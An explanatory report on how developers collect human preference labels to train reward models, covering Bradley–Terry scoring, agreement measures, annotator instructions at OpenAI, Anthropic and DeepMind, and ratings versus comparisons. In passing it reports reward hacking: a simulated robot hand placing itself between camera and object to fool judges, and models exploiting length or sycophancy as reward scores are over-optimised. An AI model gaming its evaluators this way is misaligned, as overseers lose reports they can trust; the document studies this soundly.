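# Collecting human preferences for qualities that are hard to define: methods, problems and evidence

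## How judgements of examples stand in for a definition

Developers collect human preferences to train AI systems towards qualities that people recognise more easily than they define, such as honesty, good judgement or good writing. They ask people to judge which of a system's outputs are better, then train a second model to predict those judgements. The predictions replace a written definition as the target of training. The people who judge the outputs are called annotators, and a preference label is an annotator's recorded answer about which of two or more outputs is better. The best-known early demonstration of this practice did not involve language, but it is now a standard stage in training large language models.

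### A backflip without a formula

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. Normally somebody has to write a formula for that reward. Here the robot began by moving randomly, and the researchers compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, marking which looked more like a backflip. A model learned from their answers to score the robot's movements, and the robot practised against that score. After 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, it could do a backflip, land upright and repeat. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post about the experiment, reports that the robot meanwhile accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice.

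The team at OpenAI also wrote a formula for a backflip by hand, which multiplied backward rotation by a factor that grew with height and a few other quantities. Writing it took two hours, and the robot did learn to flip from it, though the team called the result "a lot less elegant". Judging examples therefore saved time and produced a more elegant flip, but the people who assessed the elegance had also built the method.

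Better evidence comes from tasks that already had a true score, which the researchers hid from the learning system. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the real reward. Most of these comparisons came from contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description and took three to five seconds per pair. Results on seven Atari video games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The system trained on human labels never got past the first level of Q*bert. People can recognise a quality only in what they are shown, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Q*bert were hard to follow.

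### From outputs to a trained model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the same loop to text, using summaries of Reddit posts. They started with a language model trained to imitate human-written summaries. For each post, they gathered several summaries from this model and other sources, and asked annotators to pick the better of two. This kind of judgement is called a comparison, whereas a rating scores a single output. The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons.

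Next they trained a reward model to score new outputs as the annotators would. It was a copy of the language model with an added final layer that produces a single number. Finally, the language model wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made the language model more likely to write summaries that scored well. To keep the language model close to its starting point, the training subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the summary's probability rose above what the original model would have given it. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

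Annotators preferred the summaries of a small model trained with RLHF to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the gain came from length, since the RLHF models had learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their preference rates by about five percentage points.

The steps repeat because an improving model produces outputs that no annotator has yet judged. Christiano and colleagues tested collecting labels only at the start of training. In the game Pong, the resulting system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played endless identical rallies.

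Some newer methods leave out the separate reward model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the most prominent of these, direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the preference labels. It makes the same assumption as the older procedure about how a label arises, so the quality of the labels matters just as much.

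### The Bradley–Terry model

That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one output to the other. If output A has score *a* and output B has score *b*, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. For a difference of 0.41, exp(−0.41) is about 0.66, and 1/1.66 gives 60%. For a difference of 2.20, exp(−2.20) is about 0.11, and 1/1.11 gives 90%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' points predicting how often the stronger one wins.

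Training uses the formula in reverse, starting from the annotators' recorded choices and searching for scores that would have made those choices likely. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the model gave A a 90% chance, the penalty is 0.11 when the annotator chose A and 2.30 when the annotator chose B. If 60 out of 100 annotators choose A, the total penalty is smallest when A's score is 0.41 higher than B's. The amount of disagreement between annotators therefore determines how large a difference in quality the model assumes.

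The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 5.41 and 5.00 give the same prediction as 0.41 and 0, and a score by itself does not mean that an output is good. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer is often only the better of those on offer, and that both may be wrong. The formula also cannot distinguish a group in which everybody leans slightly towards A from one in which 60% firmly want A and 40% firmly want B. Liu and colleagues note that the standard version assumes that all annotators share one underlying preference, and warn that the estimated scores can be biased when this is false.

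Collectors can adjust the formula if they know how people make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, even when the choice is obvious, because people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate. Under that assumption, the predicted chance of choosing the higher-scoring option at a difference of 2.20 is 86% instead of 90%, and it never exceeds 95%, however large the difference.

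### Over-optimisation

A reward model is most reliable for outputs like those the annotators compared, and reinforcement learning moves the language model away from such outputs. Over-optimisation means raising the reward model's score until it no longer tracks the quality that the developer wanted to measure. Stiennon and colleagues observed this with human judges. They trained a series of models, optimising each more strongly for the score, and found that the summaries first improved and then got worse, until higher scores went with lower human preference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the curve in more detail by replacing the annotators with a large reward model, which gave them a "true" score for every output. They then drew *n* outputs at a time and kept the one that a second, smaller reward model scored highest. As *n*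 grew, the true score followed the curve *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the original model's usual ones and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to unfamiliar outputs. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training examples, the reward model continues to reward length after it has stopped helping. More comparisons raised the true score and reduced over-optimisation, but in their tests a penalty for moving away from the starting model did no more than stopping early would have done. Their labels matched the true score exactly by design, so the experiment does not measure the difference between what annotators mark and what people actually want.

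### Agreement, and why it is not accuracy

No answer key exists for a good summary, so collectors usually check labels against other labels. Agreement is how often annotators give the same label. A raw percentage overstates it, since two people who answer at random will also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

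If two annotators each choose the left-hand output half the time, by chance they would both choose left on a quarter of the pairs and both choose right on another quarter, for 50% agreement. If they agree on 70% of the pairs, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer dominates. If both annotators mark 90% of answers as harmless, chance agreement is 82%, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17.

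Stiennon and colleagues had a particular reason to watch agreement rates, because annotators in an earlier project had liked summaries that copied heavily from the source and had given good marks to summaries the researchers thought fairly poor. For the new project, the team wrote detailed instructions, answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Afterwards, annotators agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons. Even the researchers, who had designed the task together, agreed with one another on only 73%, and the difference between the two rates was within the margin of error. If the choices were evenly balanced, those percentages would correspond to kappas of about 0.54 and 0.46.

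The 77% agreement figure measures how well the annotators had learned the researchers' idea of a good summary, but no agreement figure can settle whether that idea was right. Stiennon and colleagues thought it safe to use their own judgement as the standard for summaries, but advised against doing so on tasks where people disagree about what a model should do. For those tasks, they would bring in members of the groups that the technology affects.

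Annotators can also agree because they all make the same mistake. In another experiment that OpenAI described, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, the hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Anyone watching from that camera would have been fooled, so a second annotator would have agreed with the first. High agreement can therefore occur when a convincing but false answer has misled the annotators, or when their answers don't reflect a stable opinion.

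### Random error and shared bias

More labels help when annotators make independent errors, but not when they share a bias. Suppose each annotator independently picks the better of two summaries 60% of the time. The majority of 101 labels is then right about 98% of the time. But if a common habit, such as a liking for length, leads each annotator to pick the worse summary 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding labels makes the wrong result more certain. The training data for a reward model rarely includes 101 labels for one pair, but the model pools labels across many similar pairs, which has much the same effect.

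A reward model can still learn from preference labels when many of them are random. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports experiments that replaced different shares of the training labels with random answers. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models on which guessing scores 50%, accuracy was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half random and 53.2% with all random.

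*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extended the test to the optimisation step. A large reward model again stood in for people, and the researchers drew its answers from Bradley–Terry probabilities, so 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from what its scores implied. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and recorded the highest true score they could reach by using those models to select outputs. The score grew with the number of comparisons along nearly the same curve as with clean labels, with a slightly looser fit. The curve is very flat because the gain rises with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Leaving aside the fitted constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the gain by only about 1.4. A collector who already has many labels can therefore expect little from more of the same.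 However, the errors were independent by construction and the study used no human labels, so it does not measure how much harm shared errors do.

For shared errors, the case rests more on argument than on measurement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a framework for auditing data for shifts in judgement caused by annotators' condition while they work. These shifts go in one direction, are concentrated in certain kinds of prompt and can affect everyone working under the same conditions. A reward model cannot distinguish them from real preferences, so it is likely to learn them, and optimisation can then make them more visible in the outputs. Not every consistent error does damage, however. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, accuracy was between 80.8% and 84.6% after a systematic shift of the labels. The dangerous errors are presumably those that favour some feature of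 the outputs, because the language model can produce more of that feature.

Training can also magnify a bias that annotators hold only weakly or not at all. When annotators edited summaries to improve them and the edits made them shorter, human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues did so only 62.6% of the time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) varied one surface feature of an answer at a time and found the same pattern more widely. The presence of these features correlated at +0.36 with trained models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's, and the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of the evaluations. Careful annotation may not prevent this, because a reward model can pick up any feature that happens to be more common among the chosen answers.

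### The choices a collector makes

Collectors have to deal with shared bias through the way they collect labels, which involves several decisions. Each of the nine cases below tests one or more of these decisions.

Researchers must first decide whether to ask annotators which output is better overall or to have them judge separate properties. Stiennon and colleagues used comparisons for training, but for part of their evaluation they asked for ratings of coverage, accuracy and coherence as well as overall quality. Small changes in the instructions can matter a good deal. In one of the 2017 robotics tasks, the researchers asked people to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot was "standing upright", and the robot learned considerably better than it did from artificial labels based on the true reward.

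The format of the answer is a separate decision. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave them more consistently than scores. Their experiment comparing the two formats used artificial labels, so it tested what a reward model learns from each format rather than how consistently people answer. Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robotics tasks, but neither format was consistently better on the Atari games. Comparison scales also vary. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale that allows no tie. Developers often reduce these answers to a plain choice between A and B before training, which discards the strength of preference they had asked for.

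Collectors must also decide whom to ask. The researchers who devised the backflip task judged it themselves, while Stiennon and colleagues hired and trained freelancers and the staff of labelling companies. Other collectors ask specialists or the users of a product. Lambert regards it as an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers. A different judge might be less inclined to reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

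Annotators may also need help to see what they are judging. For the robot hand, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that viewers could estimate depth. This solved the problem, which extra labels from the same view could not have done. Annotators judging text might be helped by a source document, a search tool, a discussion with other annotators or criticism written by another model.

Finally, a collector may not need to ask anyone for judgements. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 for human preference data as small, and expects much of the data delivered in the early weeks to be wasted. It is cheaper to use choices people already make, such as when they pick one of several pictures from an image generator or press a chatbot's thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In mathematics, a program can check which of two answers is correct and create the label. However, chatbot users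 press those buttons for their own reasons, and nobody tells them which quality the developer has in mind.

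## Helpful, honest and harmless chat: how much to tell annotators

A developer who asks annotators whether a chatbot's answers are helpful, honest and harmless must decide how much to tell them about what it considers a good answer. Three laboratories made different choices. OpenAI gave a small, screened team detailed guidelines when training InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows users' requests (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Anthropic let annotators decide largely for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant (Bai, Jones and colleagues, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). DeepMind divided good behaviour into 23 rules for its chatbot Sparrow and asked annotators about each rule separately (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues,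 *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). Newer systems replaced these models long ago, but the papers are still useful because they report who the annotators were and what they were told, as well as the results.

### Who judged, and how the laboratories chose them

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive content, such as violent or political text, and ranked outputs by overall quality. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own answers, so the test favoured people who already judged as they did. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of seven, and named the cultural groups whose sensitive speech they felt able to recognise.

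Bai and colleagues at Anthropic selected annotators by checking their writing instead of their labels, on the assumption that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers. They invited US workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and found that about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read some of these workers' conversations and kept the workers whose dialogues were varied and sophisticated. They vetted freelancers from Upwork in a similar way and ended up with a regular group of about 30. A larger pool of Mechanical Turk workers mainly did the tasks about harm. Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", but a few dozen people seem to have supplied most of the judgements.

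DeepMind's annotators completed an interactive tutorial before they started, and the researchers used comprehension checks to improve data quality. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) cites Sparrow as an example of a project that expected its annotators to be educated and have excellent English.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators did not represent the people who would use the model. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Among 28 of Anthropic's regular annotators, 20 had a degree.

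### What annotators saw and read

OpenAI's annotators saw requests that customers had typed into a test page, along with some written by annotators, and ranked four to nine outputs for each. They had to infer what the customer wanted and skip requests that were too unclear. The guidelines that OpenAI published come from the final evaluation of the model. The researchers explained "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" in a sentence each and added examples. A helpful answer follows the user's intention, does not ramble and does not assume that "football" means the American game. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer points out that she did not. For borderline cases, the researchers told annotators to imagine which output they would rather receive from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you".

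OpenAI revised its guidelines during the project. At first, annotators marked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how somebody might use it. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output denigrated a protected group or contained violent content.

At Anthropic, annotators wrote their own side of the conversation. After each message they saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one and continued from there. Bai and colleagues write that their goal was "not to define or prescribe what 'helpful' and 'harmless' mean", but they did give annotators a page of expanded instructions. In it, they asked annotators to consider whether a response was a "thoughtful, honest, and reasonable attempt" to help, and warned them not to reward the model for false statements. In one example, a user asks what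 a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. The researchers called an exact figure "a terrible response" because the model could not look up prices. They also discussed difficult cases with the regular annotators every day on Slack. Anthropic's instructions were comparatively loose, but they still described common failures and left only the rest to the annotator.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic warned annotators that the model often invented web addresses, but the annotators still often preferred responses with links that did not work. The researchers had not expected them to check many facts.

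DeepMind gave its annotators two tasks. In one, they read an unfinished dialogue and picked the best of several possible continuations, much as Anthropic's annotators did. In the other, they received a single rule and tried to make Sparrow break it. They then rated whether it had done so on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers kept each rule short enough to understand on its own, as in "Do not make statements which are threatening." They drew many of the rules from existing research on harmful language and asked a lawyer about those on medical, legal and financial advice. Some rules still relied heavily on the annotator's judgment, such as the one against microaggressions, defined as statements that communicate bias "in subtle ways".

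### When help could cause harm

Sometimes the most helpful answer is also harmful, for example when a user asks how to rob a bank. OpenAI's annotators gave outputs a single overall ranking, so they needed to know which quality came first. For the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, it reversed the priority: "For most tasks, being truthful and harmless is more important than being helpful." A much more helpful output could still win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low. Ouyang and colleagues say that the evaluation priority reflected what they cared about, but that using it in training would have required difficult decisions about when the model should refuse. The finished model, InstructGPT, usually did what users asked, even when this could cause harm. When the researchers asked for toxic text, its outputs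 were much more toxic than GPT-3's.

Anthropic avoided the conflict by collecting two separate datasets. Annotators working on helpfulness chose the better response. Those working on harm did red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, and chose the *more harmful* response at every turn. Neither group had to weigh one quality against the other, so the researchers set the balance when they mixed the data for training. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of label did much worse than chance at predicting the other, but larger models trained on a mixture learned both fairly well. Because each red-teaming conversation continued from the more harmful response, the data covered bad behaviour thoroughly but was probably less useful for teaching good behaviour. Bai and colleagues advise others to have annotators choose the better response instead.

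DeepMind also kept the judgements apart when it trained Sparrow. It trained one reward model on preferences and another on rule violations, then added their scores during reinforcement learning. Training on preferences alone made people like the answers more but also led to more broken rules. With both scores and further filtering of its answers, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it break that rule. Glaese and colleagues point out that separate labels let a developer change the weight of each rule later without collecting new judgements. But many of the people who judged overall preference had never worked on the rules, so they may have favoured answers that broke them.

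### How many labels, and how much agreement

| Source | Labels used to train reward models | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings of 4–9 outputs for 33,207 prompts | 72.6% among annotators who labelled the training data; 77.3% among a separate group |
| Bai and colleagues | About 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm | About 63% between annotators and researchers |
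| Glaese and colleagues | 49,861 new comparisons, 23,412 from an earlier project and about 27,500 ratings of rules | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53 for specific harm rules and 0.37 for a general one |

These totals measure different things. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so OpenAI's prompts produced between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and Ouyang and colleagues found that treating these pairs as separate examples made a reward model learn badly. In most cases only one person ranked the outputs, which kept costs down but made it impossible to see which items were contentious. DeepMind limited annotators' exposure to distressing material, so its ratings were spread unevenly across the rules. It collected 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions but only 284 for the one against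 sexual aggression. Sparrow improved least on several of the rules with little data, including those on insults and stereotypes.

The agreement figures are also hard to compare. If the choices were evenly balanced, Anthropic's 63% would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.26, compared with 0.45 for OpenAI's 72.6%. Anthropic's figure is low even though Anthropic had excluded comparisons in which the annotator reported only the weakest preference. But Anthropic measured annotators' agreement with researchers, while OpenAI measured agreement between annotators. Bai and colleagues also found that annotators who raised harder topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the responses were harder to tell apart. They suspected that the roughly 320 comparisons they checked were unusually difficult too.

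Screening does not explain OpenAI's higher figure. The separate group of annotators, who came from the same suppliers but did not take the screening test, agreed with one another more often than the screened annotators did.

### The case for loose instructions

Bai and colleagues argue that human feedback is most valuable where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". Detailed guidelines can lead annotators to apply the designers' incomplete account of a quality instead of their own intuitions, and the designers then learn little new from the labels.

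The Sparrow project provides some support for this. DeepMind asked some annotators to get the model to produce any harmful response, without assigning them a particular rule to target. At least 19 of 566 such dialogues contained harms that none of the specific rules covered, and these harms all involved dangerous information or misinformation. That is only about 3%, but annotators targeting a single rule had no reason to look for these cases.

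Guidelines can also introduce mistakes. OpenAI told its annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT's answers were too hedged. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the answer was that nobody could accurately predict the result. An error in the guidelines biases all annotators in the same way, whereas individual misunderstandings partly cancel out.

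This may be why Anthropic's labels worked despite the poor agreement. Its largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. It also chose the right answer 86% of the time on a separate set of comparisons that tested helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while another laboratory had reported an average human score of 75%. On the few comparisons where the model was confidently wrong, it had scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. The model had learned a lot about good answers from the annotators' intuitions, but it was weaker where facts needed checking.

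### The case for detailed instructions

Detailed instructions help ensure that all annotators answer the same question. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean thorough and another takes it to mean brief, the reward model learns a mixture that neither intended. Little in OpenAI's labels seems to have been specific to individual annotators. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on labels from four-fifths of their annotators, the models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the annotators whose labels they were trained on.

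Developers still influence annotators when they give them few instructions. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers have published about their methods, argues that guidelines and training for new annotators heavily shape their behaviour, even though they keep considerable discretion. Anthropic's annotators read worked examples and discussed hard cases with the researchers, so their intuitions were partly shaped by the developer. With written guidelines, outsiders can at least see what the developer asked for.

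Specific questions also direct attention to problems that people would otherwise miss, even when the instructions list those problems. DeepMind gave annotators who were looking for harm in general a list of all its specific harm rules, but they still produced fewer violations of any given rule than people who were targeting that rule. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which few people think of as harmful.

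People can use only a limited amount of detail. Glaese and colleagues doubted that anyone could keep more than a handful of rules in mind, and asked each annotator to judge a dialogue against no more than five. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that annotators given very detailed definitions of content categories relied on intuition instead of applying the written rules. They also tended to assign only one category to conversations that belonged in several. Language models followed the same definitions more closely, which is an advantage only if the definitions are right.

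### Tests that changed only the instructions

The three projects cannot show which approach is better because they differed in their models, prompts, annotators and answer formats as well as their instructions. Even a large difference in the quality of the finished chatbots would have many possible explanations. Ouyang and colleagues called for more research on how instructions affect the labels and the model's eventual behaviour.

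A test within the Sparrow project comes closer. Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 dialogues and had two people independently judge each one against every specific harm rule and against a general rule: "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful". They then combined the specific answers into a single verdict on whether the dialogue broke any of those rules. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.53 for the combined verdict (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 for the general rule (0.29 to 0.46). The dialogues were the same in both cases, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the gap. However, the combined verdict drew on many answers rather than one, so the experiment tested whether to split up a question, which is slightly different from testing how fully to explain it.

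DeepMind also compared two classifiers that predicted whether a dialogue broke any rule. The one that read the text of each rule scored a rule-breaking dialogue higher than a compliant one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a general classifier. Both learned from the same specific labels, so the result is evidence about how to use labels but not about what to tell annotators.

The clearest test of the effect of instructions alone is in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), in which separate groups of annotators labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. Two groups were asked, "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" The group with detailed guidelines reached a kappa, a measure of agreement, of 0.78. The group with only a short definition reached 0.15, no better than a third group that followed its own views. The researchers concluded that guidelines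 can lead annotators to apply a specified belief instead of their own. A company enforcing a written policy wants this, but it would defeat the purpose of a study of what people think.

Examples may not make up for a vague instruction. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) varied the wording of a task in which annotators highlighted the important words in a text. Vague instructions led to very different highlights, and showing annotators finished examples did not solve the problem.

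Together these experiments are good evidence for giving annotators precise instructions when the developer already knows what counts as a violation. They are much weaker evidence for doing so when annotators judge which chat answer is better overall, where the criteria are open-ended and often conflict. All of the experiments measured agreement or consistency, which detailed guidelines could raise while moving the labels further from what users want.

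A better test could use the design of a study on medical images. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), five labelling providers marked the same images under three sets of instructions: a short text, a longer text, and the longer text with pictures. Different people worked under each set, and the researchers refused to answer questions about the content, so annotators got no extra guidance. To adapt this design to chat, researchers would also need to train a model on each set of labels and ask independent users to compare the results.

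### How published behaviour documents reach annotators

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents that set out how each company wants its models to behave. They are much broader than the guidelines of 2022, and they may not be the instructions that annotators now follow. With InstructGPT, for example, the guidelines printed in the paper put truth and harmlessness first, but OpenAI's annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled the data used to train the model.

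To work out how a published document affected a trained model, an outsider would need to see the working instructions, the priorities that applied during training and the share of labels that came from people. Lambert calls preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. Developers and data companies agree on intricate instructions covering unusual cases and priorities, but his example of well-known published instructions is still the set for InstructGPT. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it. The largest recent releases of such data for models are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series.

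Lambert says the share of labels that people provide is also unknown for the latest models. A language model can label outputs by applying a written document directly. *Improving Labeling Consistency* recommends having a model do this while people write the document and investigate disagreements instead of judging each conversation. A company that worked this way could publish all its principles without revealing anything about human annotators, because they might have had little to do with the labels.

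## Ratings or comparisons: the same items judged both ways

People who collect preferences often choose comparisons over ratings because they expect annotators to answer them more consistently. Testing this requires the same people to judge the same items both ways, since a difference in agreement could otherwise come from the items or the annotators. Researchers have done this for chatbot answers and for paintings. In both cases, comparisons separated similar items better, but ratings recorded information that comparisons leave out and, in the painting study, took far less time.

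### Chatbot answers rated, then compared

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA collected both ratings and comparisons for about 10,000 prompts, each with two answers. Three to five annotators working through Scale AI judged most pairs. They first rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they chose the better answer, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained their choice in writing. They could mark both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look for small differences instead of avoiding a choice.

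Written guidelines listed the criteria in order of priority: following the prompt's instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators were supposed to choose "slightly better" only when the answers were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. If they could find no other difference, they were supposed to prefer the shorter answer.

The two formats gave similar results. The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength and direction of the preference. This may overstate how well the formats match, because annotators had just rated both answers when they compared them. The comparisons also added detail, because annotators showed a consistent preference for one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

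Wang and colleagues found only moderate agreement on the raw comparisons, with a weighted kappa (which penalises large disagreements more than small ones) of 0.489. They then kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair, and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart. They also dropped 22% of the remaining pairs because the judgements averaged out to no preference. Kappa rose to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings. Removing the judgements that disagree always raises agreement, so the final figure mostly describes the pairs that were left and is weak evidence that people compare more reliably than they rate.

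### What reward models learned from each format

A better test is whether one format trains a better reward model. Wang and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on different parts of the data. Copies trained on ratings learned to predict the number annotators would give, while those trained on comparisons learned scores through the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench.

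| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five properties | 92.4% |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |
| Comparisons with written reasons | 88.1% |

Comparisons that recorded only the winner did slightly worse than helpfulness ratings. They nearly caught up when the researchers multiplied the penalty for each label by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. Using strength to set a margin of 1, 2 or 3 points by which the winner's score had to exceed the loser's did not help. The two methods can give very different penalties for the same label. Suppose annotators marked one answer as much better, and the model gives it a 90% chance of winning. The ordinary penalty is 0.11, and multiplying it by 3 gives 0.32, but the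 margin method gives 1.17 because the two answers' scores are less than 3 points apart.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. They got the best results by training a model first on helpfulness ratings and then on comparisons weighted by strength of preference, which raised accuracy from 93.0% to 93.7%. Without the weighting, the second stage did not improve accuracy. These differences are small on a test of 2,985 items, so the results are stronger evidence that ratings can match comparisons than they are for any exact ranking of the methods.

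Collecting both formats may still be worthwhile, because one does not convert well into the other. In early experiments, reward models trained on comparisons created from the differences between ratings did relatively poorly. The two kinds of model also have different uses. A model trained on ratings gives scores with a fixed meaning, from 0 for unhelpful to 4 for perfectly helpful, so a developer can use it to discard every answer below a chosen level. The best model trained on comparisons gave scores from −33.5 to about 2.7 on RewardBench, and its scores have no fixed meaning.

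Training on the written reasons did not improve results. A model trained to write an explanation before naming the winner scored 88.1%, while one trained only to name the winner scored 90.0%. The researchers suggest that a model learns more effectively by working out for itself why an answer is better than by studying people's explanations, though they warn that a larger set of more structured explanations might change the result.

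The explanations were more useful for checking what annotators had paid attention to. A language model classified 77.5% of them as discussing helpfulness and 61.4% as discussing correctness, but only 5.9% as mentioning style, such as friendliness or humour. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that their guidelines had kept annotators focused on substance. But people do not always notice what sways them, and annotators who have read such guidelines have a reason not to mention a friendly tone.

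### Paintings judged by 15 experts

A painting's beauty is harder to define than the accuracy of a chatbot's answer, and experts may interpret a five-point scale for it quite differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 specialists to judge 150 Chinese paintings both by rating them and by comparing them. Five specialists judged the 50 paintings in each of three categories (flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures) on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality.

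The experts first rated every painting from 1 to 5, with examples of each score available throughout. After a two-day break, they compared paintings within their category, choosing a winner or a tie for each property. Each expert judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs of 50 paintings.

The experts agreed more when they compared items than when they rated them. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and property, and the difference tended to be larger for the more subjective properties, such as artistic conception.

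However, this measure favours comparisons. Each painting appeared in about 24 of an expert's comparisons but received only one rating for each property, so a careless comparison had much less effect on the ranking than a careless rating. The researchers therefore converted the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs, with the higher-rated painting as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. Comparisons had a smaller advantage on these single judgements, with a kappa of 0.373, compared with 0.306 for ratings. All five experts gave the same answer on 42.4% of the pairs when they compared the paintings directly and on 28.7% when the answers came from their ratings.

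Some of the remaining difference may come from the coarse scale, which gives the same score to paintings that an expert could have told apart. Familiarity may also have helped, since everyone had studied the paintings before comparing them. Still, Zhao and colleagues cite a similar result from machine translation, where annotators agreed more when they saw two translations side by side than when they marked errors in one at a time.

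To check the experts' consistency, the researchers showed each of them 30 pairs a second time, with at least ten other pairs in between. Each expert repeated between 78.3% and 93.3% of their earlier answers. These figures cover only comparisons, so they can't show whether ratings are less repeatable. The gap was also short enough for experts to remember some of their answers, unlike the three days between repeat judgements in a study of chat answers discussed later.

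### What the two formats captured

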